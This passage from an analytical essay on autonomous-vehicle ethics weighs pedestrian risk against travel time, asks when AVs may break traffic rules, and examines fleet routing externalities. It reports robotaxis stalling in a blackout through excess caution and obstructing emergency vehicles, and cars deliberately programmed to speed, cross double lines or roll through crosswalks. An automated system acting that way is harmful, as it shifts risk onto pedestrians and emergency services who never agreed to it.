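The dollar values of time and of a life have both risen, so the ratio has hardly changed. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, now gives $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses in 2025 dollars. That would bring the break-even for one person back to 1.2 in a billion if the hourly value of time stayed the same. The last row of the table matters more. A car can't drop from 50 to 30 km/h instantly, and changing speed at a comfortable 2 m/s² before and after the 60 m adds another 1.1 seconds.

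A chance of one in a billion is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into how often somebody steps out. Suppose that a pedestrian hit at 36 km/h has a 1 in 20 chance of dying. Using the 2026 figures without the extra seconds, slowing is worthwhile for a lone rider if somebody steps out 12 m ahead more than once in 39 million passes. For eleven people, the threshold is once in 3.6 million. At a crosswalk near a school, the first threshold is probably easy to exceed, and the second may well be too.

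The calculation doesn't justify driving at 30 km/h everywhere. Kapania and colleagues cite 5,987 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2016, when Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is fewer than two deaths per billion miles, or about 0.07 deaths for every billion times a car drives 60 m. An average stretch of American road would have to be 18 times as deadly to pedestrians before slowing down was worthwhile even for one person, although the average includes freeways and leaves out injuries. The parked van matters because it marks a place where the risk is far above average.

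The same prices apply to the imaginary fleet that saved 28,000 hours a year but caused two more injuries. At $21.80 an hour, the time is worth about $600,000, so the slower approach is better if each injury costs more than $300,000, about 2% of the value of a statistical life.

### What the prices leave out

Governments put dollar values on time and safety because they can't avoid trading one against the other. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel. An agency that refused to put a number on delay would still be choosing how much delay to impose, and so would an AV developer. The objections concern what these particular values include.

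One concerns who gains and who bears the risk. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people weigh safety in private decisions, such as which job to take or which product to buy. Someone who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay bears the risk and also receives the money. At the crosswalk, the rider gains the 2.9 seconds while the pedestrian bears the risk. The gain is larger than the loss overall, but the pedestrian receives none of it. Goodall's objection to moving away from the truck applies here too.

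Goodall also warns against using the value of a statistical life when a death is fairly certain. A figure of $9.4 million for road safety spending doesn't permit anyone to kill a person by paying that sum, and rescuers don't use it to decide whether to dig for trapped miners. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply with the probability of death. This fits the blocked crosswalk rather well. From 60 m away, the risk is only one in a billion and applies to nobody in particular. Once a shoe is visible under the van, a particular person is at risk, and it would be grotesque for the planner to keep giving the rider's time the same weight against that person's life.

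The department sets the value of time as a percentage of average hourly income. If an operator used its own riders' incomes instead, and they earned twice the average, the break-even risk would double, and the car could pass the van faster because its passengers were well paid. Using a national average avoids this but is somewhat less accurate.

Pedestrians can lose time too. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, notes in its figures for public transport that federal guidance doubles the value of time for people who are waiting. If the same rule covered people on the kerb, a pedestrian who waited five seconds for the AV to pass would lose time worth more than three times what the rider lost by slowing down. Any calculation that counts only the time of people in vehicles is biased towards speed.

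Kapania's controller does not account for pedestrians' fear. It accelerates when a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, and in the simulations this kept the car at least 2 m away. A real person who hears a car speed up towards them might still be frightened at that distance.

Fear also affects the crash count. Parents who think a crosswalk is dangerous stop letting their children use it, and injuries there fall because fewer children cross. The formula would count this as an improvement. A planner that estimates the chance of a hidden pedestrian from past traffic could make matters worse. Where few people cross, the car would learn to approach fast, and even fewer people would then cross. Some pedestrians would start at a disadvantage. In Portland research cited by Himmelreich, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and the Black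 pedestrians waited a third longer.

*Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars (2024)* raises the possibility that people who expect driverless cars to slow down will cross more boldly outside crosswalks and disrupt traffic. It treats this as a problem and recommends street design as part of the remedy, though the people crossing benefit from the added freedom. Street design could also solve the original problem of the blocked view, since banning parking next to crosswalks gives every driver a clear view.

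### The costs of caution

An AV that slows for a van may surprise the driver behind. If that driver brakes just as hard but after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the change in speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h uses up 8.3 m of the gap, and stopping completely uses up 20.8 m. A driver following one second behind at 50 km/h has only 13.9 m, so the first manoeuvre is uncomfortable and the second causes a crash. The risk of a rear-end collision is therefore more a reason to slow early and gently than a reason not to slow, because an AV that keeps its speed past the van may have to stop suddenly.

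The problems caused by caution can grow quickly when many cautious cars are on the road at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and of others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that the cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles.

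Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It didn't report how many cars stopped or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings are little help in judging how often the system failed.

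A check that delays one car by a few seconds can delay a fleet far more. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 12. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 12 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor handling of such queues may have lengthened the delays further, and that wireless links may have failed or the cars may have rejected the advice they received. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, the order in which staff free the cars matters.

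The pricing formula would leave out most of this. It values every person's lost time at $21.80 an hour, which is too low for a patient in an ambulance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. Smith says that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco already subsidise the industry with their work, and he wants companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. He also says that a car which pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably deserves a lower rating on the industry's scale of automation.

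During the outage, Waymo suspended service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders, and it began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This software change is a judgment call about the same trade-off as at the crosswalk. With fewer checks, the cars obstruct traffic less but are presumably slightly more likely to cross when they shouldn't.

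### What crash rates can show

Waymo ended its account of the outage by citing more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. It later counted 7 crashes that injured pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, against an estimated 93 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could plausibly correspond to between 3 and 14 crashes over that distance, and even 14 would be 85% below the human estimate.

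Such a record is good evidence that replacing human drivers with these cars prevents injuries to pedestrians, but it is little help in deciding how fast the cars should pass a parked van. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car with sensors on every side can have a much lower injury rate even if it approaches crosswalks too fast when its view is blocked. A fleet that slowed to a crawl at every van would also have an excellent pedestrian record, but it would delay the people behind it, and a count of injuries doesn't include those delays.

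A better speed would also take a long time to show up in the totals. Suppose 2 of the 7 crashes happened at blocked views, and a slower approach would have prevented one of them. Waymo would have to drive about 14 billion miles at each speed setting to tell a rate of 6 from a rate of 7 with reasonable confidence. At 200 million miles a year, that would take 70 years per setting. Hard braking and near misses at crosswalks are much more common than injuries, so an operator could learn from them sooner if it knew how often a near miss turns into a crash.

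## When to depart from a traffic rule

An AV can pass a parked van at any of several legal speeds, but to pass a slow cyclist on a road with a solid double line, it may have to break a traffic rule. Human drivers break rules like this every day, usually without anyone minding, but it is less clear that a developer should program an AV to do the same.

### The cyclist and the double line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 specialists in automated driving a short video and a written description of the following case. An AV is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if it keeps its speed. It approaches a cyclist riding half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid vehicles to cross in either direction, and no safe passing zone is in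 view, but the opposite lane is empty.

The interviews were semi-structured: everyone got the same questions but answered most of them in their own words. Before watching the video, the experts said what an AV should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted these answers into thirteen categories of reasons. Ten were obeying the law, appearing fair and courteous, protecting the environment, treating people equally, saving time, winning public acceptance, adapting to local customs, reducing risk, communicating with other road users and keeping passengers comfortable. The other three were watching the road constantly, warning a human driver in time to take over, and not relying on that driver to stay alert.

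After the video, the experts predicted what would happen next. Some thought the AV would stay behind the cyclist, because its makers program it to obey the law and because waiting seemed safer. Others expected it to overtake, and five of them imagined a human driver taking the wheel to do so. At least six experts also volunteered the view that the AV should overtake, because a car driving slowly behind a bicycle holds up traffic, annoys its passengers and makes the cyclist nervous. Only one, a specialist in AV law, said that it should stay behind.

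The study draws on a theory of "meaningful human control", which holds that an automated system should respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act a certain way. In this case the same reason, safety, could support either action. One expert thought it safer to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another to overtake, because slow cars disrupt the traffic around them.

Which of them is right depends largely on how far the AV can see. Suppose the AV is travelling at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h, and the AV must gain 30 m on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return. This takes 5.4 seconds, during which the AV covers 60 m. An oncoming car at 40 km/h also covers 60 m, so the AV needs at least 120 m of clear road, plus a margin. With 300 m in view, crossing the line adds little risk. If a bend hides everything beyond 80 m, the AV can't tell whether it has enough room, even if the visible part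 of the lane is empty. Waiting adds 90 seconds to the trip for every kilometre behind the bicycle.

Overtaking a car doing 30 km/h would take 240 m of clear road on the same assumptions, twice as much. A line that marks where it is unsafe to overtake cars will therefore also forbid some safe overtakes of bicycles. British law allows for this by letting drivers cross such a line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, as one of the experts pointed out. But the exception is narrow and would not cover a cyclist riding at 12.5 mph, half the speed of an AV doing 25 mph.

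Six against one is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then referrals. Twelve of the 18 were academics, and all but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. Most of the 18 gave no clear verdict on what the AV should do, because the main question called for a prediction. The experts ranked the options later in the interview, but the researchers left those rankings for future work. The paper also counts one expert among those who favoured overtaking but elsewhere describes the same person as an advocate of strict rule-following. The interviews are more useful as a list of reasons a developer ought to consider.

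Suryana and colleagues turn the answers into three guidelines. An AV should always put safety first, it should obey the law by default, and it may depart from the law for comfort, efficiency or the environment as long as safety is "fully maintained". Taken literally, this condition would rule out the overtake that most of the outspoken experts wanted, because driving in the oncoming lane always adds some chance of a head-on crash. If a small added risk is acceptable, the guideline needs a numerical limit, which the paper doesn't give.

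### Four other rules

The same conflict arises with other rules, although the people who gain and lose are different.

| Rule | Departure | Purpose of the rule | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | Matching faster traffic | Fewer and less severe crashes | Passengers and drivers behind | Anyone the car hits |
| Stay off the pavement | Mounting the kerb for an ambulance | A space for pedestrians without vehicles | The patient | People on the pavement |
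| Give way to people in the road | Edging through a crowd that will not part | Protection from injury | Passengers and drivers behind | Whoever cannot or will not move |
| Keep out of the cycle lane | Stopping there to let a passenger out | Separation of bicycles from motor traffic | The passenger | Cyclists who must ride around the car |

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reforms in Britain, asked about the first three departures in a consultation that began in 2018. Between 123 and 125 people and organisations answered each question, including insurers, AV developers, police bodies and cycling groups. Respondents chose to take part, so their arguments are more informative than the totals.

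About 60 respondents said that an AV should never exceed the speed limit, and a similar number would let it do so in some cases, within the margin that the police tolerate. That margin is 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) replied that the margin reflects the limited accuracy of speed measurement and a decision to pursue more serious offenders, and does not entitle anyone to drive faster.

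An extra 5 mph matters a good deal to a pedestrian. With the half-second delay and hardest braking from the crosswalk example, if a car going 30 mph could just stop in time for someone, the same car going 35 mph would hit them at about 21 mph. The higher speed would save its passengers 17 seconds per mile. Motorways normally have no pedestrians, and the argument for matching the speed of other traffic is stronger there. Transport Canada told the commissions that differences in speed between vehicles can be a significant factor in crashes.

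The RAC, a British motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists for its response. Two-thirds would let an AV exceed the speed limit to keep traffic flowing, and 85% would allow it for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. A poll of motorists leaves out many of the pedestrians who would bear the risk. The poll also rests on the assumption that speeding can make an overtake safer, which the transport researcher Phil Goodwin called a "folk myth" in his own response.

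Of the 124 respondents, 70 said outright that an AV should be able to mount the pavement (sidewalk) to make way for an ambulance, but only 46 would let it do so to keep traffic moving. The safety charity Brake accepted the manoeuvre at low speed if the developer could show that it was safe. A bus industry body suggested a maximum of 5 km/h, at which an AV could stop within about 1.2 m even with gentle braking.

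Driving slowly reduces the danger, but it doesn't help people who need to know that the pavement will stay free of cars. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% said that AVs should never mount the pavement, and one respondent pointed out that deaf or blind people might not know an ambulance was coming. Carmakers expect a technical remedy. If ambulances broadcast their approach by radio, cars could clear the road much earlier and would rarely need the pavement.

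Several respondents wanted a human in the car to take over in such cases. The Metropolitan Police said that the software should always obey the law and that any departure should be left solely to the human. This divides responsibility clearly, but a robotaxi has nobody to take over. Its passenger may be a child, or someone who uses it because they cannot drive.

The consultation also asked whether an AV could ever "edge through" pedestrians if this carried some chance of injuring someone who did not move. About 60 of the 125 respondents were strongly against it, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. The question's mention of possible injury probably contributed to the strong opposition. One vehicle safety consultant distinguished between creeping forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the car touch them.

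Charles Fox, who studies how AVs and pedestrians negotiate priority, gave the strongest argument in favour. If pedestrians learn that a car will always stop, he argued, they will take priority every time and the car will make no progress. Suppose that stepping out gains a pedestrian a benefit b, and that with probability q the car carries on and causes a harm h. Stepping out pays when

b > q × h

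If q is zero, it always pays. Fox concluded that the software must contain some small probability of carrying out its threat.

Fox allowed, however, that the threat could be something unpleasant other than injury, and the safety consultant suggested, to provoke debate, that the car could spray water. The ten seconds a pedestrian saves by stepping out are worth 6 cents at the federal value of time, so a 1 in 330 chance of a soaking should deter someone who would pay $20 to avoid one. A wheelchair user stuck in the crowd can't respond to any threat, and so would only be harmed by it. Fox's premise is also too strong for real streets. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among pedestrians and do make progress, perhaps because most people don't step in front of a car just because they can.

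Stopping in a cycle lane is probably the most frequent of these conflicts for a taxi service, though it seems trivial compared with the others. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to enter or park in a cycle lane with a solid white edge during its hours of operation. Suppose a passenger takes a minute to get out and 300 cyclists use the lane each hour. About five of them will have to move into the traffic to get past, and the passenger may open a door in front of another. If the car instead stops in a traffic lane used by 400 cars an hour, it will hold up six or seven drivers. If it goes on to a legal space 50 m away, the passenger will have to walk for about 36 seconds.

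For most passengers, the 50 m walk is the fairest option, because the person who benefits from the trip also bears the inconvenience. An exception for someone who can't walk that far would be easy to defend. Companies have a commercial incentive to stop in the cycle lane, since riders like to be dropped at the door. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a regular Waymo customer complains that the cars sometimes wait for her across the street.

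### Strict compliance, necessity and good driving

People who want AVs to obey every rule point out that such cars are predictable and that the police can easily tell when one has gone wrong. PACTS added that a manufacturer could hardly escape liability for a crash if it had deliberately programmed the car to break the law. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, feared that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive.

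*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a fleet that obeys the traffic code would also give legislators a more reliable way to make roads safer. Human drivers often ignore a new speed limit, but such a fleet will change its behaviour as soon as the code changes. The engineer Chris Gerdes explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the work grew out of Ford's corporate policy of always following the law.

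On the double-line road, a strictly compliant AV stays behind the cyclist. Its passenger may be late, and the drivers behind may lose patience and overtake both the AV and the bicycle, which is more dangerous than overtaking the bicycle alone. In Britain the same AV could pass if the cyclist were slow enough. A strictly compliant AV therefore behaves differently on identical roads, depending on how carefully each legislature wrote its exceptions.

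D'Amato and colleagues want strict compliance with an exception for emergencies, modelled on the legal defence of necessity. In Florida, this defence requires that the defendant faced a real and imminent threat of significant harm, did not intentionally cause it, and had no reasonable alternative to breaking the law. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused. Their proposed rule lets an AV break the traffic code only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful action would do so and obeying the code would cause greater harm. The AV must not endanger a third party in the process.

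This exception does not let the AV overtake the cyclist, because missing a meeting is not an emergency and staying behind is a lawful alternative. The AV could cross the line to avoid the cyclist if they fell in front of it, provided nobody was coming the other way. The ambulance is a harder case. Florida's defence covers a threat to a third person, which might include the patient, but the rule for AVs covers only collisions. An AV that followed that rule strictly could not pull onto an empty pavement to let the waiting ambulance pass.

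Courts developed the necessity defence for people who faced an emergency and had to account for their choice afterwards. A developer can foresee some of these emergencies and often has another option, such as a lower speed, which makes it harder to say that there was no alternative. Even in an emergency, breaking the rule may not help. Just over half of respondents to the British consultation would let an AV mount the pavement to avoid a collision, but Transport Systems Catapult replied that swerving would very rarely be the best course on 30 mph streets. The car's sensors might also miss people coming out of buildings.

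D'Amato and colleagues give the AV more freedom where the traffic code is vague. Some codes let drivers cross into the opposite side of the road to avoid an "obstruction", and the AV could count a double-parked vehicle as one. A developer could try to count a slow cyclist as an obstruction too. The judgment call would then depend on how the developer interprets a word, and few people outside the company would know how it made that decision. It is better for the developer to take the matter to the regulator, as the paper recommends when a clear rule seems to hinder travel without improving safety.

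The remaining position is that an AV should drive as a good human driver would. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) describes socially compliant driving as predictable behaviour that meets other road users' expectations, including informal rules. Reed (2021) argues that a strict ban on breaking traffic rules could make roads less safe. Many respondents to the British consultation thought an AV should have the same options as a human, and Transport for London wanted it to make judgment calls in unusual situations.

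A good human driver would probably cross the double line if the road ahead were clear for long enough, and otherwise wait. This seems the most sensible answer, but it depends on someone deciding what a good driver does. Ordinary practice can't settle that, as the distances that Austrian drivers leave to cyclists show. One expert in the Dutch study would have AVs exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when that is safer, but would not let them copy local drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts. Both opinions are reasonable, but they come from a view about safety, not from watching how people drive. British law uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, and someone must still decide what such a driver would do.

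The disagreement over the double line would mostly disappear if the law let drivers cross it to pass a bicycle whenever they could see far enough ahead. A strictly compliant AV and one that imitated a good driver would then do the same thing, and other road users would know what to expect. Legislators can't write an exception for every situation, but passing a bicycle is common enough to be worth the effort.

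### What deployed cars do

Waymo's cars used to be known in San Francisco for their politeness. During 2025 they became more aggressive, and Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city and that passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. The rules prohibit both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

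Going around the stopped truck deliberately departs from the letter of the rule, but it is defensible. It is easier to justify than overtaking the cyclist, because the truck may not move for half an hour, while a car behind a bicycle still makes progress. D'Amato and colleagues could also accept it where the traffic code lets drivers go around an obstruction.

Another change is better for the passenger but worse for pedestrians. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described Waymo's cars starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Many human drivers do the same, although it is technically against the rules, and it saves a second or two. One man told Bindley that a Waymo had caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he was past the front of the car.

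Autonomous cars sometimes break traffic rules that their makers meant them to follow. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn in front of a sign that forbade it, and a remote operator apologised through a speaker. The police could not issue a citation because California law at the time had no way to cite a car without a driver. Residents have also reported Waymos rolling through stop signs, but the company says it designs its cars to stop completely. A fair test of whether a departure is deliberate is whether the company defends it when asked. Waymo defended crossing the double line, but not the U-turn or the rolling stops.

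The events on California's freeways in November 2026 look like errors too. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. A week later, the state banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, where it had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A more assertive driving style might make such mistakes worse, because a car that misreads a scene does more harm if it keeps going than if it stops.

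Tesla lets its customers make part of the choice about when to depart from a traffic rule. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system still needs a human to watch the road. Drivers can pick a driving style and set the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. In October 2025 Tesla added a style called Mad Max, which "comes with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry style.

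The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about the new style and said the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Shepardson, 2025). Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes (Claims Journal, 2025). A speed setting fits the warning from Transport Systems Catapult rather well, because Tesla sells the higher speed as a feature, the driver takes the legal blame, and people outside the car bear much of the added risk without any say in the setting.

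A robotaxi has no driver to blame when it breaks a traffic rule. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles. The regulator listed four reports and no crashes, and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cars may have a fault that stops them recognising school zones, or they may recognise the zones and still keep up with faster traffic because someone chose that policy.

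Parking is the offence with the most records. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. The total covers illegal parking of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the cars blocked a cycle lane.

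The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. If one illegal stop in 200 led to a ticket, each stop would cost the company 58 cents on average, a low price for stopping at the passenger's door. Fines at that level would do little to keep a fleet out of cycle lanes, so compliance would depend mostly on the operator's own decision to obey the rule.

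## Which route to take

An AV that obeys every traffic rule still has to choose which streets to use. Human drivers choose from habit or follow an app, which they can ignore. An AV's software both picks the route and drives it, so a preference for one street over another applies across the whole fleet.

### How software scores a road

Routing software treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by links. It gives each link a weight and searches for the route with the lowest total. The simplest weight is travel time, so a 500 m street with a limit of 30 km/h has a weight of 60 seconds. Commercial systems consider more than travel time. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017) report in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* that Microsoft's Bing uses dozens of features, such as road type, number of lanes and past traffic, and adds a penalty for turns.

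A more general score for a route would be

cost = Σ (tᵢ + a × rᵢ + b × nᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time spent on link i, rᵢ is the risk of a crash there and nᵢ is the nuisance to people who live beside it. The weights a and b convert risk and nuisance into minutes. Software that minimizes only travel time sets both weights to zero, which is also a judgment about what risk and nuisance are worth.

In his essay for New America, Lin uses the navigation app Waze to show that the fastest route may be more dangerous because it has more junctions, left turns or pedestrians. Apps such as Waze generally default to the fastest route, so users take on a risk they don't know about. If there is a crash, the company could be liable for making a dangerous choice without the user's consent, and for ignoring information that was easy to get, such as insurance and government records of where crashes happen. According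 to Johnson and colleagues, Waze became notorious for sending drivers into accident-prone turns across traffic, and later began to favour simpler turns.

Lin's point applies even more strongly to an AV. A driver following a navigation app can see a bad junction and refuse to turn there, but an AV's passenger may be reading and not notice it.

The method used for the crosswalk gives a rough idea of how much extra risk is justified by the time a faster route saves. At the same federal values, two minutes of one person's time are worth 73 cents, so the slower route is better if it lowers the chance of a death by more than 53 in a billion. American roads have roughly 12 deaths per billion miles driven, so a 53-in-a-billion risk equals that of more than four miles of average driving. A few awkward left turns may add less risk than that, which would make the fastest route better, although counting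 injuries as well as deaths would favor the slower one.

The passenger gains the two minutes and also bears much of the risk, which was not true at the crosswalk. Telling passengers about the risk and offering them the slower route would therefore largely meet Lin's objection about consent, but it would not help the pedestrians at the extra junctions.

### When everyone takes the shortcut

Lin also describes complaints about "flocking", in which an app sends groups of cars through quiet neighbourhoods that were not designed for heavy traffic. The traffic could endanger children who play in the street, and its noise could lower home values. These are externalities, the effects of a choice on people who had no part in it. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) also lists wear on roads that local people must pay to repair, danger outside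 schools, and traffic jams that make it harder to reach hospitals.

An example similar to one the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920 shows how this happens even if every driver acts sensibly. A thousand cars choose between a main road and a residential street. The main road always takes 10 minutes. The street takes 10 minutes multiplied by the share of cars that use it, so it takes 5 minutes with 500 cars and 10 minutes with all 1,000.

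The street is never slower than the main road, so a driver who wants to save time will always take it. All 1,000 cars end up there, and each trip takes 10 minutes, so the shortcut saves nobody any time.

If x is the share of cars on the street, the average trip in minutes is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × 10 = 10x² − 10x + 10

The average is lowest, at 7.5 minutes, when x is one half and each road has 500 cars. One more car on the street would save its own driver 5 minutes but slow each of the other 500 cars by a hundredth of a minute, which also adds up to 5 minutes.

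If each car on the street also imposes a burden on the residents equivalent to 2 minutes, through noise, danger and difficulty in crossing, the total per car becomes 10x² − 8x + 10. This is lowest at x = 0.4, so the best number of cars on the street falls from 500 to 400.

| Cars on the street | Average trip | Residents' cost per car in total traffic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 min | 0.0 min | 10.0 min |
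| 400 | 7.6 min | 0.8 min | 8.4 min |
| 500 | 7.5 min | 1.0 min | 8.5 min |
| 1,000 | 10.0 min | 2.0 min | 12.0 min |

For every additional minute of burden that each car places on the residents, 50 fewer cars should use the street. At 10 minutes per car, none should.

Traffic data can supply almost everything in this example except the residents' 2 minutes. Sensors can count cars and measure noise, but they can't show how much a quiet evening is worth compared with someone else's shorter trip. House prices give some indication, since people pay more to live on quiet streets. However, people with less money can pay less for quiet, so software that relied on house prices would tend to send traffic past poorer homes. A survey would avoid that problem, but residents who knew its purpose would have a reason to exaggerate how much they value quiet.

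Researchers often model app users as drivers who each minimise their own travel time, as *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) explains. They call the resulting loss of efficiency the price of anarchy. Here it is 10 divided by 7.5, or about 1.33, so trips take a third longer than they need to. The measure does not include effects on the residents.

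An app can't fix this by recommending the main road to 600 drivers, because any of them could save time by ignoring it. An AV operator, however, can choose its cars' routes. Suppose it has 100 of the 1,000 cars and keeps them all on the main road. Its passengers still take 10 minutes, as they did when everyone used the street, but the other 900 cars now take 9 minutes and 100 fewer cars pass the residents' homes. A fleet of 600 cars could produce the best split by itself. Its passengers would then spend 10 minutes on a trip that took everyone else 4, and many would probably switch to a competitor.

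### What happens to other streets

The evidence that apps send traffic onto small roads is less clear than the complaints suggest. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models a freeway and the streets around it. When nobody uses an app, most cars stay on a slow freeway while the nearby streets remain quick. As more drivers use apps, they leave the freeway until all the routes take the same time, as in the two-road example. The streets they move to have traffic lights and stop signs and handle the extra cars less efficiently.

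A study of Los Angeles, quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), found that app-based routing could add 340,000 vehicle miles on local roads. That figure comes from a model, not traffic counts. It doesn't show how many streets would share the traffic, which would matter a good deal to residents.

More recent simulations suggest the opposite. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. It took trips from GPS data, requested routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers following them from 0 to 100%. The other drivers took a slightly imperfect version of the fastest route.

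When everyone followed a navigation service, cars used 4% to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. Traffic moved towards highways and other major roads, which make up only about 6% of the network. These roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

This is good evidence that navigation services do not always push traffic onto back streets, but it doesn't show that the residents who complain are wrong. The researchers asked for routes on future dates, so the services used typical traffic and could not react to a crash or roadworks, which is when there is most reason to send cars down a side street. The simulated drivers without an app also knew the road network fairly well, whereas a real driver might never find the side street. And total traffic on small roads can fall even as traffic on one convenient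 street rises sharply.

It is also unclear whether a city should prefer concentrated traffic. Doubling the traffic on a road raises its noise by about 3 decibels, whatever the starting level, so ten more cars an hour on a street that had ten add as many decibels as a thousand more on a road that had a thousand. That is a strong reason to keep cars on the main road. But people who live on the main road already have the most noise, and they could reasonably argue that other streets should take some of the traffic.

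A route that is good for one car can be bad when thousands of cars receive the same advice, so choosing a greener route for each car does not guarantee lower emissions overall. TomTom's eco-routing, which trades travel time against fuel, produced much the same pattern of emissions in the simulations as the other services. In heavy traffic in Rome, four of the services eventually raised emissions above the level without any navigation service, by as much as 9%. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by about a fifth.

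### Scenic, safe and simple routes

*Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) says that researchers had not studied the effects of routing across several aspects of city life at once. Johnson and colleagues had already looked at more than travel time. They generated about 5,000 random trips in each of four cities (San Francisco, New York, London and Manila) and compared the fastest routes with routes chosen for beauty, safety or simplicity. For San Francisco and New York, they also used records of real taxi trips.

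The table gives the average number of turns for trips in San Francisco between points about 10 km apart.

| Route | How the software chooses it | Turns | Where traffic goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Least time at the speed limit | 10.6 | Baseline |
| Scenic | Most beautiful of up to 1,000 fast routes | 14.0 | From highways to parks and the waterfront |
| Safe | Fastest route that avoids high-crime areas | 11.3 | To highways and streets around those areas |
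| Simple | Least complicated junctions | 7.7 | To highways |

To find scenic routes, the software scored small squares of each city using the words people attached to Flickr photos and wrote in tweets posted there. These routes spent 25 to 50% more of their travel time on slow roads, which mostly run through residential areas. In San Francisco, they also cut the share of the trip spent on highways by 70%. Choosing scenic routes for passengers can therefore increase traffic for people who live in pleasant areas.

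Google has patented a more automated approach. *Scenic route-based navigation directions* (Hasan, Hluchan and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model on roads that already have scenic scores, so that software can assess the roads on each candidate route. Such a system would need a separate measure of nuisance to avoid the same side effect.

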